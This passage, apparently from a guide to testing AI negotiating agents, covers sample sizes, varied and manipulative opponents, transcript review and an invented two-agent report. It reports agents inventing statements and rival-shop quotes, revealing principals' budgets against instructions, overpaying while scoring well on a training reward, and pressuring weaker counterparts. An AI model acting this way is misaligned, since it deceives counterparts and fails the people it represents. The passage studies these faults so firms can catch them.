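If an agent never breaks its limit in 400 cases, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 75 violations in 10,000 such cases. If it breaks its limit once in the 400, that upper bound rises to about 1.2%. A firm that wants to rule out rates above 0.1% needs about 3,000 cases without a violation.

The formula assumes independent cases, but many tests reuse the same scenarios. Tabacof and Joglekar built each agent's 1,152 test negotiations from 64 random seeds, each used 18 times with different products and buyers. They treated the results as 64 groups when calculating their margins of error. In the extreme case where all 18 negotiations in each group go the same way, seeing no violations would rule out only violation rates above about 5%.

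All the agents should face the same scenarios, as in a weight sweep. If the firm tests many versions and picks the one that scores highest, some of that agent's lead will be luck, so the firm should test it again on new scenarios.

### Vary the opponents

GPT-5.4 captured 53% of the surplus in TERMS-Bench and almost none in Microsoft's marketplace. One obvious difference among several is the counterpart. In TERMS-Bench, a program sets the counterpart's prices and moves them towards its limit, while in Microsoft's marketplace a language model made the seller's decisions. A firm can't assume that a good score against one kind of counterpart will carry over to another.

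The opponents should come from several model families, since one of Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers improved only against a model related to its training partners. They should also include hard and soft bargainers, because both can be difficult for an agent. Zhang and colleagues used six kinds of counterpart, and most models gained the least against the adversarial one, which bargained hard and applied pressure in its messages. Every model also did worse when the counterpart's messages gave honest clues about its attitude than when they gave few clues. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to agents conceding too much to warm counterparts.

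Tests should include opponents that try to manipulate the agent. When Microsoft included such opponents, all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused adversarial meeting requests, and the outcomes of the calendar tasks got much worse. Agents refused more often in the marketplace, where a hostile request may be easier to recognise.

In real markets, the agent may also have competitors on its own side. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) had nine kinds of negotiator compete as shippers and carriers in a simulated freight market. After the agents agreed on prices, a matching procedure chose which deals went ahead. One carrier agent, trained by reinforcement learning in one-on-one negotiations, won a match 62% of the time when the two sides were balanced, 84% when carriers were scarce, and 16% when shippers were scarce.

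The agent's match rate fell to 16% in that market, but it still averaged $40.80 per negotiation, counting failures as zero. A second agent, trained against rival carriers, won a match 92% of the time but averaged $36.40. A firm that compared only match rates would have judged the second agent far better, even though it earned less on average.

The test should use the same software and time limits as the real service. In the freight market, a 70-billion-parameter version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 won a match only 2.5% of the time because its replies kept exceeding a 90-second limit on the researchers' computer.

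None of these benchmarks used people as counterparts, so a firm also needs to test its agent against human negotiators and in a small field trial. Anthropic's *Project Deal* offers a useful design, which ran four copies of an employee marketplace at once and carried out the trades from only one. Two copies used Claude Opus 4.5 for everyone, and the other two randomly assigned each person either Opus or the weaker Haiku. In the copy whose trades were carried out, 69 agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

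Anthropic ran several copies of *Project Deal*, so it could compare how different agents traded the same goods. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. A firm could similarly have two agents negotiate the same purchases and honour only one set of deals, as long as it told the sellers beforehand. However, the participants were volunteers from one company and Claude represented both sides, so the trial is weak evidence about haggling with strangers.

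### Change the weights and instructions

A principal's fairness or risk weight is an estimate, so the firm should check what happens if it is slightly wrong. It can start by rescoring the saved results with a higher and a lower weight to see whether a different agent would score highest.

Rescoring can't show how an agent would have behaved if its designer had trained it on the other weight. The firm has to retrain the agent at each end of the plausible range to find out, or select agents from an earlier weight sweep. If the offers jump within that range, as they did from $65 to $80 in the earlier example, the principal should choose between the two results.

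Agents that work from written instructions need a similar check. Microsoft told its agents to consult every source and push for the best outcome for the user. This raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace, but barely changed GPT-4.1's. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its chance of selling or on the prices it paid. Aggressive sellers earned about $6 more per item sold, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they set beforehand. If an agent hardly responds to instructions, the principal can't rely on instructions to correct its conduct.

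The firm should also change inputs that shouldn't affect the agent's offers. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with larger budgets accepted prices sooner and got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest average discounts. Some of this gap is automatic, because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only close at a discount. A cleaner test would raise the $100 buyer's budget to $120, keep the item's value and the other shop's $90 price the same, and check that the agent's offers don't change.

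### Read the transcripts

Outcome scores don't show how the agent got its results, so someone should also read a sample of conversations. They should mark each time the agent disclosed a private limit, stated something false, or put unfair pressure on the other side, for example by inventing a deadline or persisting with someone who seemed confused.

What an agent discloses can explain why it got a poor price. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price, often after revealing their budget when the seller asked for it. The buyers had instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary.

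False statements are harder to judge. One of Anthropic's agents, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Nobody had asked it to make this up. Another agent said its boots had holes in them while haggling over the folding bike, but its user had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and the other participants could probably tell it was a joke. The firm's rules should distinguish between false statements that could mislead someone and obvious role-play.

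Counting specific moves can help explain a change in results. Hua and colleagues' buyer opened below its target price 3% of the time before training and 78% afterwards. But moves that look skilful don't always lead to better deals. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) required agents to say what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

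The firm can check whether its agent pressures weaker counterparts by comparing the agent's results by the strength of the other side and reading the most lopsided negotiations first. In *Project Deal*, the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, although the mix of items may explain part of the difference. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 paid 7% to 14% less when it bought from weaker models than when it bought from a copy of itself. Such gaps don't prove misconduct, but a firm should know if its agent earns most of its money from counterparts who don't understand what they are agreeing to.

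The lopsided cases can't show how often the agent makes false statements overall, so the firm also needs a random sample. If 100 random transcripts contain no false statements, the true rate could still be about 3%. A language model can screen the remaining transcripts, as long as a person checks some of those it didn't flag.

### An example report for two buying agents

Suppose a firm wants an agent to buy the item worth $100, which another shop sells for $90. The firm's stated utility is the amount it saves compared with $90, plus 10 cents for each dollar the seller gains. It expects the seller's cost to be $60 in 80% of negotiations, $94 in 10% and $110 in 10%.

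The developer trained agent A on the saving from the $100 budget, divided by the gap between the budget and the seller's cost, with 0 for no deal. Agent B's reward measured savings from $90 instead. The firm tested each agent in 400 negotiations at each cost, against several model families, and also scored both agents on A's training reward. These invented results show what the report might look like:

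| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **All cases, in the expected proportions** | | |
| A's training reward | **0.503** | 0.460 |
| Firm's utility per negotiation | $11.56 | **$12.48** |
| **Seller's cost $60** | | |
| Average saving compared with $90 | $13.50 | $14.50 |
| Seller's average gain | $15.75 | $11.00 |
| Deal rate | 97.5% | 85% |
| Average saving in the worst 10% of cases | −$3.00 | $0 |
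| Firm's utility against hard bargainers | $11.67 | $11.10 |
| Firm's utility against soft bargainers | $18.48 | $20.10 |
| Deals above $90 | 30 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| **Cases with no acceptable deal** | | |
| Deals when the cost was $94 | 300 of 400, all at $97 | 0 of 400 |
| Deals when the cost was $110 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| **100 random transcripts per agent** | | |
| Disclosed the budget or limit | 22 | 2 |
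| Made a false claim | 3 | 5 |

The firm chooses B. Agent A has the higher training reward partly because it buys at prices the firm would refuse. When the seller's cost is $94, paying $97 earns A a reward of 0.5, although the firm loses $7 by not going to the other shop. The cases with a cost of $110 didn't expose this fault, because both agents correctly walked away from all of them.

B's lower deal rate isn't a serious problem, since the firm can buy the item for $90 whenever talks fail. When the seller's cost was $60, B's utility was about $0.53 higher, with a margin of error of $0.95, so those cases alone aren't enough to justify choosing B. Across all the cases, B leads by $0.92, with a margin of error of $0.76. B would still lead if the firm raised the value it places on each dollar of the seller's gains to as much as about 33 cents.

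The firm could stop A from overpaying by blocking every purchase above $90. If every blocked purchase ended without a deal, A's utility would rise to about $12.10, too close to B's for this test to tell them apart. The firm would still prefer B, because A revealed its budget or limit in 22 of the 100 transcripts.

But B isn't ready to negotiate unsupervised. Its five false claims were quotes it had invented from other shops, so the firm lets it mention a rival price only when the purchasing software has supplied one. The firm also blocks B's purchases above $90, because an agent with no violations in 400 cases could still have a violation rate of 0.75%. The firm then starts B on a small trial with human sellers, whom the test didn't include.
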